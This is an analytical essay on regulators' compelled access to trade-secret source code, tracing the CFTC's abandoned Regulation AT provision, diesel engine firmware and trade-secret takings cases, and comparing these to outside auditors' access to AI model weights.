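# Regulators' compelled access to proprietary source code in finance, vehicles and medical devices, and what it suggests for AI model weights

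## Source code, firmware and model weights, and the ways a regulator can examine them

Software now controls much of what regulators oversee, including the orders a trading firm sends to an exchange, the fuel that enters a diesel engine and the dose an infusion pump delivers. The maker controls the code, and few people outside the company can read it. A regulator who wants to know whether such a product obeys the law can observe it in operation, question the maker, or examine the code. Examining the code is the contentious option because it is often a trade secret and sometimes the company's most valuable asset. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), since many developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) keep the models themselves private.

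Three US agencies faced this problem earlier with more ordinary software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US markets in futures and swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil or a currency. It registers many of the firms that trade in these markets but does not approve their trading programs before use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets and enforces national limits on vehicle emissions, and a car maker must obtain an EPA certificate before selling a new model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, most foods, and medical devices. It must approve the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and clear most moderate-risk ones before sale, but it exempts most of the simplest, such as tongue depressors.

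### What there is to examine

Source code is a program's instructions as programmers write them, in a form people can read. The lines below are a simplified version of what a trading firm might write to stop an oversized order.

```
limit = value of "max_order" in the settings file

if order_size > limit:
    block the order
    write time, order_size, "blocked" to the log
else:
    send the order to the exchange
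    write time, order_size, "sent" to the log
```

If the settings file gives max_order as 500, the program blocks an order for 600 contracts. If somebody changes the 500 to 50,000, the same order goes to the exchange, even though the code has not changed. The setting is a parameter, a value that a program reads when it runs and that can change its behaviour. A regulator who read only the code would learn that the firm has a limit, but not whether the limit restrains anything.

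The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a proposed rule that the agency later abandoned, defined source code as commands in a language "readable by natural persons" and also counted parameters, configuration files and logic built into electronic circuits. Its examples of parameters included order price, order quantity and position size.

A log file is a time-ordered record of what a program did as it ran. If the log shows that an order for 600 went out at 10:14, the limit at 10:14 cannot have been 500, whatever the settings file contains today. At a June 2016 CFTC meeting with the trading industry, participants described searching the log files early on when an order went wrong, because the cause might be a person, the market data, a changed parameter or the code itself.

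Software in a car or a pacemaker usually leaves the factory as firmware, the compiled software stored in a device, which people can read only with effort. The compiler has translated the source code into numbers for the processor and removed the names that made it readable. The limit in the example would remain only as an unlabelled 500 at some address in memory. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the workings of diesel engine controllers from firmware, using leaked technical documents and files that match addresses in the firmware to names and units.

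Their work also shows that code and parameters can come from different companies. Bosch built the controllers and developed their software, and each car maker then adapted a controller to its own car models by setting parameters called calibration constants. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the car makers wrote any of the code. Similarly, several commenters told the CFTC that trading firms that license their systems from a vendor have no access to the code. A regulated company may therefore have no source code to show the regulator.

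Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with a small amount of ordinary code, they make up the model and are enough to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that they capture what the model has learned. A language model also needs a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a description of its architecture, and code to run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires these pieces, along with the weights, for a model to count as "open-weight".

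AI researchers call weights parameters, but weights are very different from a parameter like max_order. A person chose the 500 and can explain it. Training sets billions of weights together, and no single weight represents an order limit or anything else a reader could look up. If the firm replaced the lines above with a model that had learned to avoid large orders, an inspector would find no 500 to check. The inspector would have to run the model and experiment on its internal activity, instead of learning about it mainly by reading, as with source code.

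### Forms of examination, from documents to a copy

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, proposes ranking kinds of access by how close they bring the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. The principle also applies, roughly, to ordinary software. To see what each form of examination can find, suppose that the trading firm has added one more line to its code, which raises the limit to 50,000 in the last five minutes of each trading day.

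The mildest form of examination is reading the maker's documents. Here they would probably give the limit as 500 and leave out the exception, since the maker decides what to write down and what to send. But documents vary enormously. The sheets that describe Bosch's engine software specify the inputs and outputs of each unit, so a reader who has them hardly needs the source code. Documents can also cover matters that the product does not reveal. For AI, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, methods, internal test results and similar information. The paper also puts source code in this group, which makes sense for a trained model because the code that trains and runs it does not contain what it learned.

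In a black-box test the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. An examiner who submits orders for 400 and 600 contracts at noon will see the first go through and the second fail, and will conclude that the limit works. The method requires no secrets from the maker, and it tests the product itself rather than a description of it. But the results are faithful to how a product behaves in practice only if it behaves the same way under test, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in calling black-box audits of AI systems guaranteed to be faithful. Even without deceit, the examiner has to guess which inputs matter, and one who tests only at noon will miss the rule for the last five minutes. Casper and colleagues argue that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from outputs alone.

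Logs would show at least the effects of an undocumented line of code. A logged order for 5,000 contracts sent at 15:57 would contradict the documents. The log would not show why the order was sent, however, and a changed parameter would leave the same trace as an extra line of code. Logs also contain only what the programmers chose to record. The 2016 proposal would have required firms to keep the logs they already generated, but not to generate any. Logs are more sensitive for the firm than a test, because they show its actual trading.

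In an inspection at the maker's premises, the regulator's staff read the code and the settings, so they would find the line. This is the first form on the scale that amounts to white-box access, meaning access to a system's internals, and the files can stay in the building. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries already use for such visits: on-site document rooms, escorts, personnel screening, and accounts that expire automatically. Examiners can also work remotely. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

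A regulator with its own copy no longer depends on the maker's cooperation. Staff can spend months on it, bring in specialists, and rerun the program on old market data without disclosing which line interests them. How much this adds for AI is debatable. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of audit techniques, the only thing full white-box access allows that de facto white-box access through the developer's interface does not is copying the parameters. The comparison assumes the interface is reliable, but an auditor who uses it has to trust that the model behind it is the one the developer sells. Having a copy removes part of that doubt.

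The maker's risk also changes at this point, more for weights than for code. A rival who obtained the trading firm's code would learn its methods but would still need capital and fast connections to the exchange to profit from them. Anyone who obtains a model's weights and has enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, and a stolen copy would be no easier to recover.

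### Legal routes

A regulator can obtain this material through at least five legal routes, which differ in who can start them, whether the agency needs to suspect anything, and how the company can resist.

A records-inspection duty is a standing legal duty to keep certain records and show them to a regulator on request. In 2016, the CFTC's general rule, Rule 1.31, required firms to keep records for at least five years, readily accessible for the first two, and to produce them at their own expense in whatever form the agency's representative specified. Staff could request records without a vote by the commissioners. The current rule requires firms to keep electronic records readily accessible for the whole retention period and to produce them promptly, according to training slides from the futures industry's trade body, FIA (2024). The duty covers only records, and whether source code counts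 as a record is disputed. In remarks published by the CFTC, one official refused to treat code that embodies a future commercial strategy as equivalent to records of past trades.

When a regulator makes evidence a condition of a licence or certificate, it does not need to demand that evidence, because a company can refuse to supply it only by staying out of the market. Emissions testing works this way. Contag and colleagues explain that in most jurisdictions, before a maker can offer a car for sale, the car must run through a fixed, public schedule of speeds on a stand that lets its wheels turn in place.

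A special call is a demand for information that the CFTC makes under its market-oversight rules, outside a formal investigation. The agency's surveillance staff have issued special calls on their own authority for years, but the 2016 proposal would have required the commissioners to approve each call for source code.

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, which the recipient can contest before a court enforces it. The CFTC's commissioners must vote to authorize one, typically in an investigation of possible violations. The law requires only that the information be "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within the agency's powers. FIA tells firms that enforcement cases about complex technology may bring requests for source code.

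Voluntary submission requires no legal power, but the company can decline to renew access. Outsiders usually get to see non-public information about frontier AI this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant this access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

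### Form and route vary independently

The legal route a regulator uses does not determine how much access it gets. Under the special call in the CFTC's 2016 proposal, staff might have read the code at the firm's own offices, received it on secure storage media or on computers with no network connection, or moved it onto the agency's systems. These options would have differed greatly for a trading firm, and the commissioners could have left the choice among them to the head of the market-oversight division.

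A strict route can go with a mild form of access. Car makers cannot sell a new model in the United States without the EPA's certificate, yet an emissions test alone gives the examiner no access to the engine software. Conversely, an AI developer under no legal duty could sign a contract that lets an outside team inspect and retrain its model. "Compelled access" can therefore mean a car on a test stand or a company's source code on a government computer, so anyone applying lessons from one industry to another has to specify both the form and the route.

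The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not explain what this means in practice, and they propose three levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information about the model. The middle level is grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, along with substantial information. The highest is white-box access with comprehensive information.

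They measure time separately, because an evaluator with two days of deep access may learn less than one with a month of shallow access. Some outside assessments of frontier models last more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic.

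## The CFTC's plan to inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena

Between 2015 and 2020 the CFTC proposed, softened and then abandoned a provision that would have let it read trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The provision was part of Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a much larger package that mostly dealt with order limits, testing of trading systems and registration of firms. The code-access provision drew some of the strongest opposition to the package.

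### Why the CFTC wanted the code

Futures trading had become automated faster than the rules had changed. In the old trading pits, brokers shouted orders to one another, and regulations even required non-erasable ink for certain orders. CFTC staff examined about two years of trading up to October 2014 and found that electronic platforms handled more than 95 percent of futures trading on exchanges. Automated trading systems were on at least one side of more than 60 percent of the volume, including almost 80 percent in currency futures and at least 38 percent even in agricultural products.

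Two accidents had shown the risks of automated trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices and stock-index futures plunged and then regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, took almost five months to produce a joint report. They traced the start of the fall to one trader's sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The trader had set a program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose in the panic. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with using automated orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash.

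The second accident happened in August 2012 at Knight Capital, a large stock-trading firm. Knight put new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders and overlooked the eighth, where an obsolete function began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes the firm built up positions that cost it more than $460 million.

Neither accident clearly shows that regulators need to read source code. Knight's new code ran correctly on seven servers, so an inspector who read it would have found nothing wrong. The fault was that the eighth server was still running an old version. In the Flash Crash, the selling program worked as its settings specified. An investigator would have needed the settings, change records and logs at least as much as the code, but the CFTC's first proposal concentrated on the code. Sarao's case is a stronger argument for access to code, because the authorities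 had to infer the purpose of his trading program and took five years to bring charges.

Commissioner Giancarlo, one of the three then sitting, doubted that past accidents justified the package at all. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2015), he counted only three disruptive US events among the CFTC's examples from the previous five and a half years, and two of those were in the stock market, where the CFTC has no jurisdiction.

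### A repository in the firm's own hands

The commissioners approved the first version unanimously on 24 November 2015, and the CFTC published it on 17 December. Giancarlo voted for it despite "serious doubts" because he wanted to hear from the industry. He later said he normally supported publishing a proposal for comment even when he had substantial concerns.

The source-code provision applied to registered firms that traded by algorithm on US futures exchanges, which the CFTC expected to number at most 420. Each firm would have to maintain a "source code repository" with copies of all the code it used in live trading and an audit trail showing who made each material change, when, and why. In the earlier example, the audit trail would have shown an inspector which programmer added the line for the last five minutes of trading and the reason the programmer gave.

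The proposal would have required trading firms to keep their source code repositories in accordance with Rule 1.31, the CFTC's general records rule, so staff could have asked for code as they asked for any other record. The rule also opened records to the Justice Department, as National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* pointed out. Before the proposal, the CFTC could obtain such information in fewer contexts, and trading firms could often negotiate how the agency would receive and hold it, according to WilmerHale's client briefing *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015).

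Rule 1.31 was also a poor fit for software. The trade body FIA and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the CFTC that its requirements for duplicate storage and indexes made little sense for code. They also said the rule might oblige a firm to retain an outside technical consultant with access to the records.

Some opponents misread the proposal as a plan for a government database of trading code, and several warned about hackers breaking into code on government servers. The CFTC replied in 2016 that it had never intended firms to send their code routinely to the agency or a third party. Each firm would keep its own repository, and the government would look at it only on request. The text of the 2015 rule supports this account, but the CFTC's reply did not answer the main objection, that officials could inspect the repository at any time for any reason.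 Giancarlo had raised that objection while accurately describing the repository as one each firm would keep for itself.

### What the commenters asked for

The CFTC received 54 comment letters in the first 90 days. Its staff then held a public meeting with the industry in June 2016, reopened the comment period for two weeks, and received 19 more. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Examining the CFTC's Proposed Rule* (2016) records a congressional hearing on the proposal that July.

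Opposition to the source-code provision was broad but not universal. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal*, a trade-press article, described the provision as "universally criticized", while estimating that 90 to 95 percent of the rule had a fair amount of support. But in its comment on the proposal, Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code provisions the most important and effective part. It argued that regulators need the code to investigate disruptions afterwards and cannot reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition with similar aims, and two individuals also backed making code a required record.

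By the middle of 2016, the CFTC and the plan's opponents were close to agreement that firms should keep their code, but they disagreed about who could demand to see it, and how. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected to a "repository" but accepted a duty to preserve code and the audit trail. It proposed that each firm adopt a way to keep its code, produce current and earlier versions, and track material changes. The Alternative Investment Management Association, another fund group, supported an obligation to keep internal repositories. Both wanted the government to need a subpoena for access. In all, the CFTC listed sixteen commenters who took that position, including the exchange operator ICE, the Minneapolis Grain Exchange, and the trading firms Citadel and Two Sigma.

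Other commenters doubted that reading the code would help the CFTC. Some said its staff would find the code unintelligible, or that the agency lacked the money to analyse it. Firms said this while also claiming that disclosure would ruin them. Both could be true, since a rival would employ better specialists, but a lack of skill at the agency is more a reason to hire programmers than to keep the code closed. Trading Technologies, a software vendor, said the agency could understand how its products worked without the source code. That may well be true of a commercial product with manuals and many users, but it is less convincing for a private program with an undocumented rule for the last five minutes of trading.

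The most useful objection was that code alone would not explain a trading event. At the June meeting, participants said that they search the logs early on. A representative of KCG Holdings, formed when Knight Capital merged with a rival after its disaster, said his firm might bring in a developer to walk through the code only after that. The CFTC agreed and added log files to the records that firms would have to keep. The KCG account does not make the code redundant, however, because the firm still reads it after the logs have narrowed the search.

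### The 2016 revision

On 4 November 2016 the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to publish a revised proposal. Chairman Timothy Massad and Commissioner Sharon Bowen voted in favour and Giancarlo voted against. The revision moved source code from Rule 1.31 to a new section, Rule 1.84, which would have worked as follows.

1. The rule would apply to firms averaging at least 20,000 trades a day over six months. The CFTC expected about 120 firms to qualify, where some commenters had feared that the original would sweep in thousands.
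2. Each firm would keep three kinds of record for five years, in their original format: the source code it used, any records tracking material changes to that code, and any logs of what its trading system did.
3. The firm would need systems that could promptly retrieve and display these records, at least as good as those it used itself.
4. To see the records outside an investigation, the CFTC would need a special call, approved by the commissioners and carried out, if they chose, by the head of its surveillance arm, the Division of Market Oversight.
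5. The firm would have to produce the records promptly and at its own expense.
6. The CFTC would keep its existing power to issue a subpoena for the same records.

The revision defined source code broadly enough to cover settings and chip logic as well as text. Fast trading firms put part of their logic on reconfigurable chips, which a definition limited to text files would have missed. The 9 percent setting in the Flash Crash program would also have counted. Trading Technologies had asked whether a trader who built an algorithm in a spreadsheet would expose Microsoft's code for Excel to inspection. The CFTC answered that the formula would count as source code but the program used to develop it would not.

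In another respect the revision was weaker than the original. The 2015 text required a firm to have an audit trail. The 2016 text required it only to keep the change records and logs it already produced in the ordinary course of business, so a careless firm would have had less to show than a careful one. After an accident like Knight's, an inspector would want a record of which version was on which server, and the revised rule would not have guaranteed that one existed.

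The revision also handled outside vendors awkwardly. A firm that used licensed software could meet the testing requirements by obtaining a certificate from the vendor and checking that it was accurate. A certificate was not enough for source code, so the firm remained responsible for producing code that another company held. Because the special call was addressed to the trading firm, the firm could be in breach if its vendor refused to provide the code. Trading Technologies had already said that it did not give customers its source code, and the Alternative Investment Management Association warned that vendors would stop serving these firms if the rules forced them to disclose it.

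### What the special call added

Giancarlo's dissent changed the subject from whether the CFTC should see code to how it should ask. As Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, put it, the issue was whether the owners of source code "have any say in the matter". His argument has five premises:

- The CFTC can already obtain source code with a subpoena.
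- A subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope, timing and manner of the demand, and claim legal privilege, before surrendering anything.
- A special call gives the owner no such opportunity.
- A vote of the commissioners does not make up for this, because the owner has no part in the vote.
- The special call is no faster than a subpoena, because both require a vote.

He concluded that the special call would deprive owners of due process and do nothing to improve oversight of automated trading. He also criticized its weak protection against leaks and suggested that courts might find the rule unconstitutional.

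The majority answered that oversight and investigation are different jobs. According to the CFTC, subpoenas belong to formal investigations, but surveillance staff may need to look at code after an unusual trading event even when nobody has been accused of wrongdoing. Massad added that surveillance staff had long reviewed sensitive business information, such as trading strategies, inventory levels and production expectations, without harming anyone's due process rights. In his view, "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines," and the same rules should cover traders who work at human speed and traders who use machines.

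The table sets out what each route would have meant for the firm.

| | Rule 1.31 inspection (2015 proposal) | Special call (2016 proposal) | Subpoena (existing law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Any representative of the CFTC or Justice Department | The commissioners, by vote | The commissioners, by vote |
| Usual occasion | Any | Market surveillance, for example after a disruption | Investigation of possible violations |
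| Chance to object before producing | None in the rule | None in the rule | Yes, in court if necessary |
| Terms of delivery | The official's choice | The commissioners' or the surveillance head's choice | Often negotiated |

Giancarlo was right about the CFTC's existing power to obtain source code. Massad himself said that the agency had protected the confidentiality of source code it obtained in the past, so the existing route had worked at least some of the time. The majority's distinction between oversight and investigation describes how the agency divides its staff, and the law draws the line less firmly. Giancarlo cited *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, to show how easily an agency can obtain an administrative subpoena. Under that decision, an agency may demand information simply because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. The commissioners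 could have opened an inquiry after a market disruption and issued a subpoena without accusing the firm of an offence.

But *Morton Salt* also weakens Giancarlo's argument. If agencies win subpoena disputes so easily, the owner's right to object protects less than his language about tyranny and the Bill of Rights suggests. A trading firm would seldom persuade a court that its order-sending code was irrelevant to an inquiry into its orders. The right mostly gives the firm bargaining power. An agency that wants the code soon and without litigation has a reason to accept terms such as reading it at the firm's offices, and WilmerHale described such negotiation as common. This bargaining power does help protect trade secrets, but it doesn't let the firm refuse access.

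The special call would have removed that bargaining power. The rule text required firms to produce the records on demand and included no procedure for objecting. A firm that refused would have broken a CFTC rule and might have had to make its case as the defendant in an enforcement action. It could perhaps have sued first, whereas with a subpoena the agency has to go to court if the firm refuses.

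Requiring a commissioners' vote was a real concession, and Massad called it a significant departure from standard practice. In one way it was stricter than a subpoena, because a single vote to open an investigation can authorize staff to issue a series of subpoenas, whereas the commissioners themselves would have had to approve a special call for code. The vote would have protected firms from curious or careless staff, but it would not have helped a firm that believed the majority was asking for too much, so Giancarlo's premise holds on that point.

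His claim about speed is only half right. The two votes might take the same time, but a subpoena that the firm contests can then spend months in court, and a special call would not. If the CFTC wants the code for a post-mortem, a delay does little harm as long as the firm has to keep the code for five years. If a faulty program is still trading, the remedy is to cut it off from the exchange, which doesn't require reading the code. Faster access would have mattered mostly between these two cases, for example when staff suspected that a firm's program would misfire again but could not tell from the logs what had set it off.

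Giancarlo also objected that nothing in the rule stopped surveillance staff from passing code to the Division of Enforcement. He was right, so enforcement staff could have received code obtained through a special call that they would otherwise have needed a subpoena to get. He was guessing when he predicted that this would become routine, but the majority could have addressed the concern by adding one sentence to the rule. They didn't, which weakens their case because it relied on keeping oversight and investigation separate.

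Massad's comparison with human traders is stronger for logs than for code. A log shows what a program did, much as a human trader's records show what the trader did. Code shows how the program will decide, including in situations that have not yet arisen. The nearest human equivalent is a trader's testimony about his methods, which an agency normally compels with a subpoena. Massad was right that surveillance staff already see forward-looking material such as production expectations, but that material concerns particular positions, while the code contains the method behind all of them.

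Giancarlo also argued in his dissent that the rule would set a precedent. He expected the SEC to copy it, followed by other US agencies that might ask for the code of Apple's iPhone or Tesla's driverless steering, and then by foreign governments. He thought the CFTC's plan would make it harder for the United States to object to China's attempts to obtain American companies' code. The point about China has some force, but the rest is speculative, because each agency would need its own legal authority and its own rule. Agencies that certify or clear products before sale would also need such a rule less than the CFTC does.

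Once the commissioners had to vote, the special call gave the CFTC fairly little. It let surveillance staff read code without a formal investigation and spared the agency a possible court fight, both to the firm's disadvantage. The retention duty was more useful, because no subpoena can recover a version of a program that the firm has overwritten, and it did not depend on the special call. The Managed Funds Association's position, a duty to preserve code combined with access by subpoena, would have given the CFTC most of what it said it needed.

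### Withdrawal and replacement

The revision drew 27 letters, whose main complaints were that the rules were too prescriptive, the risk controls overlapped and the costs exceeded the benefits. Donald Trump won the presidency four days after the commission's vote, and in January 2017 Giancarlo, the lone dissenter, became the agency's acting chairman.

In January 2017, the House passed the Commodity End-User Relief Act, a bill to reauthorize the CFTC that would have required the agency to issue a subpoena before compelling anyone to produce algorithmic trading code. The Protection of Source Code Act, introduced later that year, would have put the same condition on the SEC. Neither bill became law.

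The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in the summer of 2020, after all three of the 2016 commissioners had left. The vote was 3 to 2 along party lines, with Chairman Heath Tarbert and Commissioners Brian Quintenz and Dawn Stump in favor and Commissioners Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz dissenting. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), published on 15 July, the agency rejected three of the proposals' policies: registering additional trading firms, prescribing particular risk controls, and compelling firms to produce source code without a subpoena. It said it would not pursue proposals that forced market participants to divulge source code or other intellectual property "absent a subpoena".

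This account was somewhat one-sided. Tarbert described Regulation AT as requiring firms to produce code "upon request and without subpoena", which fits the 2015 version much better than the 2016 one, where the commissioners had to vote. According to the notice, all 19 letters from the reopened comment period expressed concern about the proposal. One came from Better Markets, which may well have had concerns but supported making source code a required record. The notice did not mention that the source-code provision had supporters, or that some of its opponents had accepted a duty to preserve code.

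The rejection has no special legal force, so a later majority could propose the idea again if it gave reasons for the change. The withdrawal also left the CFTC's power to subpoena code in an investigation as it was before 2015.

On the day they withdrew Regulation AT, the commissioners proposed a much shorter replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which the agency adopted in December 2020. The three principles impose duties on exchanges and do not regulate trading firms' code. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies from electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through risk controls before they trade. It must also notify the CFTC of any significant disruption and report what it did in response.

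Tarbert argued that exchanges understand these risks better than the regulator does and have every incentive to control them. His colleague Quintenz supported the principles because exchanges were already doing what they required, though the obvious criticism is that the principles therefore change little. The CFTC had written in 2015 that exchanges were best placed to assess the safeguards of the firms that trade on them. Its 2015 plan, however, would have had exchanges review those safeguards and let them request a firm's records on its controls, for example if its emergency shut-off triggered unusually often. Under the principles, an exchange can meet its obligations by monitoring and filtering orders from outside the firm. It could block the oversized order at 15:57 if its own limit was low enough, but neither it nor the CFTC would find the line of code that sent the order unless the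 CFTC issued a subpoena afterwards.

The withdrawal also removed the part of the plan that had the most support. Firms keep some of the evidence anyway. In 2016 CME and ICE, the two largest US exchange operators, already required certain firms that connect to them directly to keep an electronic audit trail of their orders for five years. The current Rule 1.31, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), still gives any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department access to all regulatory records. Neither source lists trading code among the records a firm must keep. FIA has since warned its members that short-lived files, processed logs and the results of model runs pose particular preservation problems, and that the CFTC has brought cases against firms that failed to keep documents relevant to an investigation. That kind of duty depends on there being an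 investigation, so a firm that overwrites an old version of its program before one begins may leave no copy to subpoena.

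## Trade secrets in a regulator's hands: the objections from seizure and from leaks

Opponents of Regulation AT argued that the CFTC would be seizing property, that code it held would leak, and that foreign governments would copy the demand. They tended to combine these objections, although each needs its own evidence. Whether an inspection takes property is a question of constitutional law. The risk of a leak depends on how well an agency guards its files, and the reaction abroad depends largely on trade diplomacy.

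### What the owner of a secret can lose

American courts have long taken their definition of a trade secret from the *Restatement of Torts*, a 1939 summary of the law. It covers any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals the secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. A patent holder, by contrast, can sue anyone who copies the invention even though it has been published.

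If rivals learned of the trading firm's undocumented rule, which lets it send very large orders in the last five minutes of the day, they could buy shortly beforehand and sell to the firm at a higher price. The firm would still have a working program, but the rule would now cost it money. The Supreme Court reasoned in the same way about Monsanto, a chemical company. The Court called it irrelevant that Monsanto's research data stayed useful to the company after disclosure, because the value of the property lay in the competitive edge of exclusive access. So the fact that the CFTC would only be making a copy does not answer a trading firm's objection.

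Even a partial disclosure can expose a trade secret. Judge Torruella (2002) recounted in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* that cigarette makers had tried to copy one another's products by chemical analysis, but could only identify the chemicals, not work out the recipe. The companies argued that a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity would make the recipe much easier to work out, and Massachusetts, their opponent, did not dispute this. Similarly, a trading program's settings file might make the program much easier to copy for a rival who had already guessed the general strategy from market data.

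### Whether inspection takes property

Giancarlo wrote repeatedly of the government "seizing" the property of source-code owners, but the constitutional protections he named were due process and the ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. Those mostly concern how an agency makes its demand, which was the subject of the dispute over subpoenas. Whether the owner loses the property is a separate question under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on that question is *Monsanto*.

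Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the EPA to register its pesticides. The EPA wanted to use such data to judge competitors' later applications, and a 1978 law also let the public request most of the data. Monsanto argued that both practices took its trade secrets. The Court agreed that a trade secret is property under the clause if state law recognises it as such. It then considered three factors: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", or roughly what an owner could fairly count on when it invested. The Court found the third factor decisive, so the outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each batch of data.

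- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not say what the government could do with the data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so neither use nor publication would be a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, a company could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from publishing them or using them for a competitor without consent. Breaking that promise would be a taking if the company did not receive adequate compensation.
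- From 1 October 1978, the law announced in advance how the EPA could use and disclose data. A company that submitted data on those terms, in exchange for a registration, could not complain when the EPA followed them.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part because she thought that publishing even the oldest data would be a taking, and that a lower court should look further into what Monsanto had expected about the government's internal use. Her distinction between publication and internal use matters for source code, because an inspecting agency needs to use the code internally but does not need to publish it.

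A successful takings claim would not have stopped the EPA. The lower court had blocked the pesticide provisions, but the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could seek payment instead, first through arbitration and then under the Tucker Act, which lets owners sue the federal government for money. A Takings Clause challenge to the CFTC's source-code rule would likewise have been more likely to lead to a claim for compensation than to overturn the rule.

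The claim would also have been weak. The CFTC does not approve trading programs, so it would have had no reason to use one firm's code to help a rival's application, the way the EPA used pesticide data. Its staff have a legal duty of confidentiality, so showing them the code would not end its status as a trade secret under the Court's account of how secrets are lost. The economic loss would be close to nothing as long as the staff kept that duty.

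The 2016 text repeated section 8(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC's governing statute, which bars the agency from publishing trade secrets. Giancarlo objected that this protection already existed, so repeating it added nothing. The protection was not new, but under *Monsanto* a written promise of confidentiality gives the owner a claim when the government breaks it. If the CFTC had deliberately published a firm's code, the firm would have been in much the same position as Monsanto was for its data from 1972 to 1978.

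In the tobacco case, the regional federal appeals court voted two to one to strike down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish trade secrets. The 1996 law required makers of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco to report the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Judge Torruella accepted that public health was a legitimate and perhaps compelling aim, but he found that a benefit that merely "could" follow did not justify destroying secrets behind brands worth billions of dollars.

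He also noted that Texas required the same kind of list, brand by brand and in order of quantity, but barred publication of trade secrets. The tobacco companies had complied with the Texas law and never challenged it. Because no court had to rule on its constitutionality, the law is evidence only of what companies will accept. It is still the closest parallel in either case to a confidential inspection of source code, and the companies that accepted it were fighting Massachusetts in court at the time.

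Massachusetts also argued that the companies could avoid the law by not selling in the state. Torruella replied that a state cannot make the right to sell a legal product depend on giving up a valuable secret. He said the pesticide makers' case was different because they had received a registration and a period of exclusive use of their data in return. An EPA certificate for a car or an FDA clearance for a device looks more like the pesticide registration. The CFTC was offering trading firms nothing comparable, which would have mattered if it had wanted to publish their code.

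These two decisions leave much unsettled. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), the tobacco case is the only one in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publication is automatically a taking because it destroys the property completely, while Torruella weighed the three factors. Scholars still disagree about whether the lack of any promise of secrecy is enough to defeat a claim, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sued California over a law that requires disclosures about training data. But these doubts concern publishing secrets or using them for others' benefit. Neither case suggests that an official takes property by reading a secret and keeping it confidential.

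A trade secret could also leak from the regulator. If hackers stole a firm's code from the CFTC, the firm could lose as much as if the agency had published it. Yet it might have no takings claim, because the test depends on what the government did, and the government would not have chosen to disclose anything. The firm would then have to rely on the agency's own precautions.

### The duties of confidentiality

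In its 2016 notice, the CFTC relied on rules that already bound its staff. Section 8(a) generally bars the agency from publishing information that would reveal a person's trade secrets, market positions or customers. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, applies to every federal employee and punishes unauthorised disclosure with a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. A CFTC regulation extends the duty to former employees, which is important because the industry hires from its regulator. The agency said it trains staff on these prohibitions every year and reminds them before they leave.

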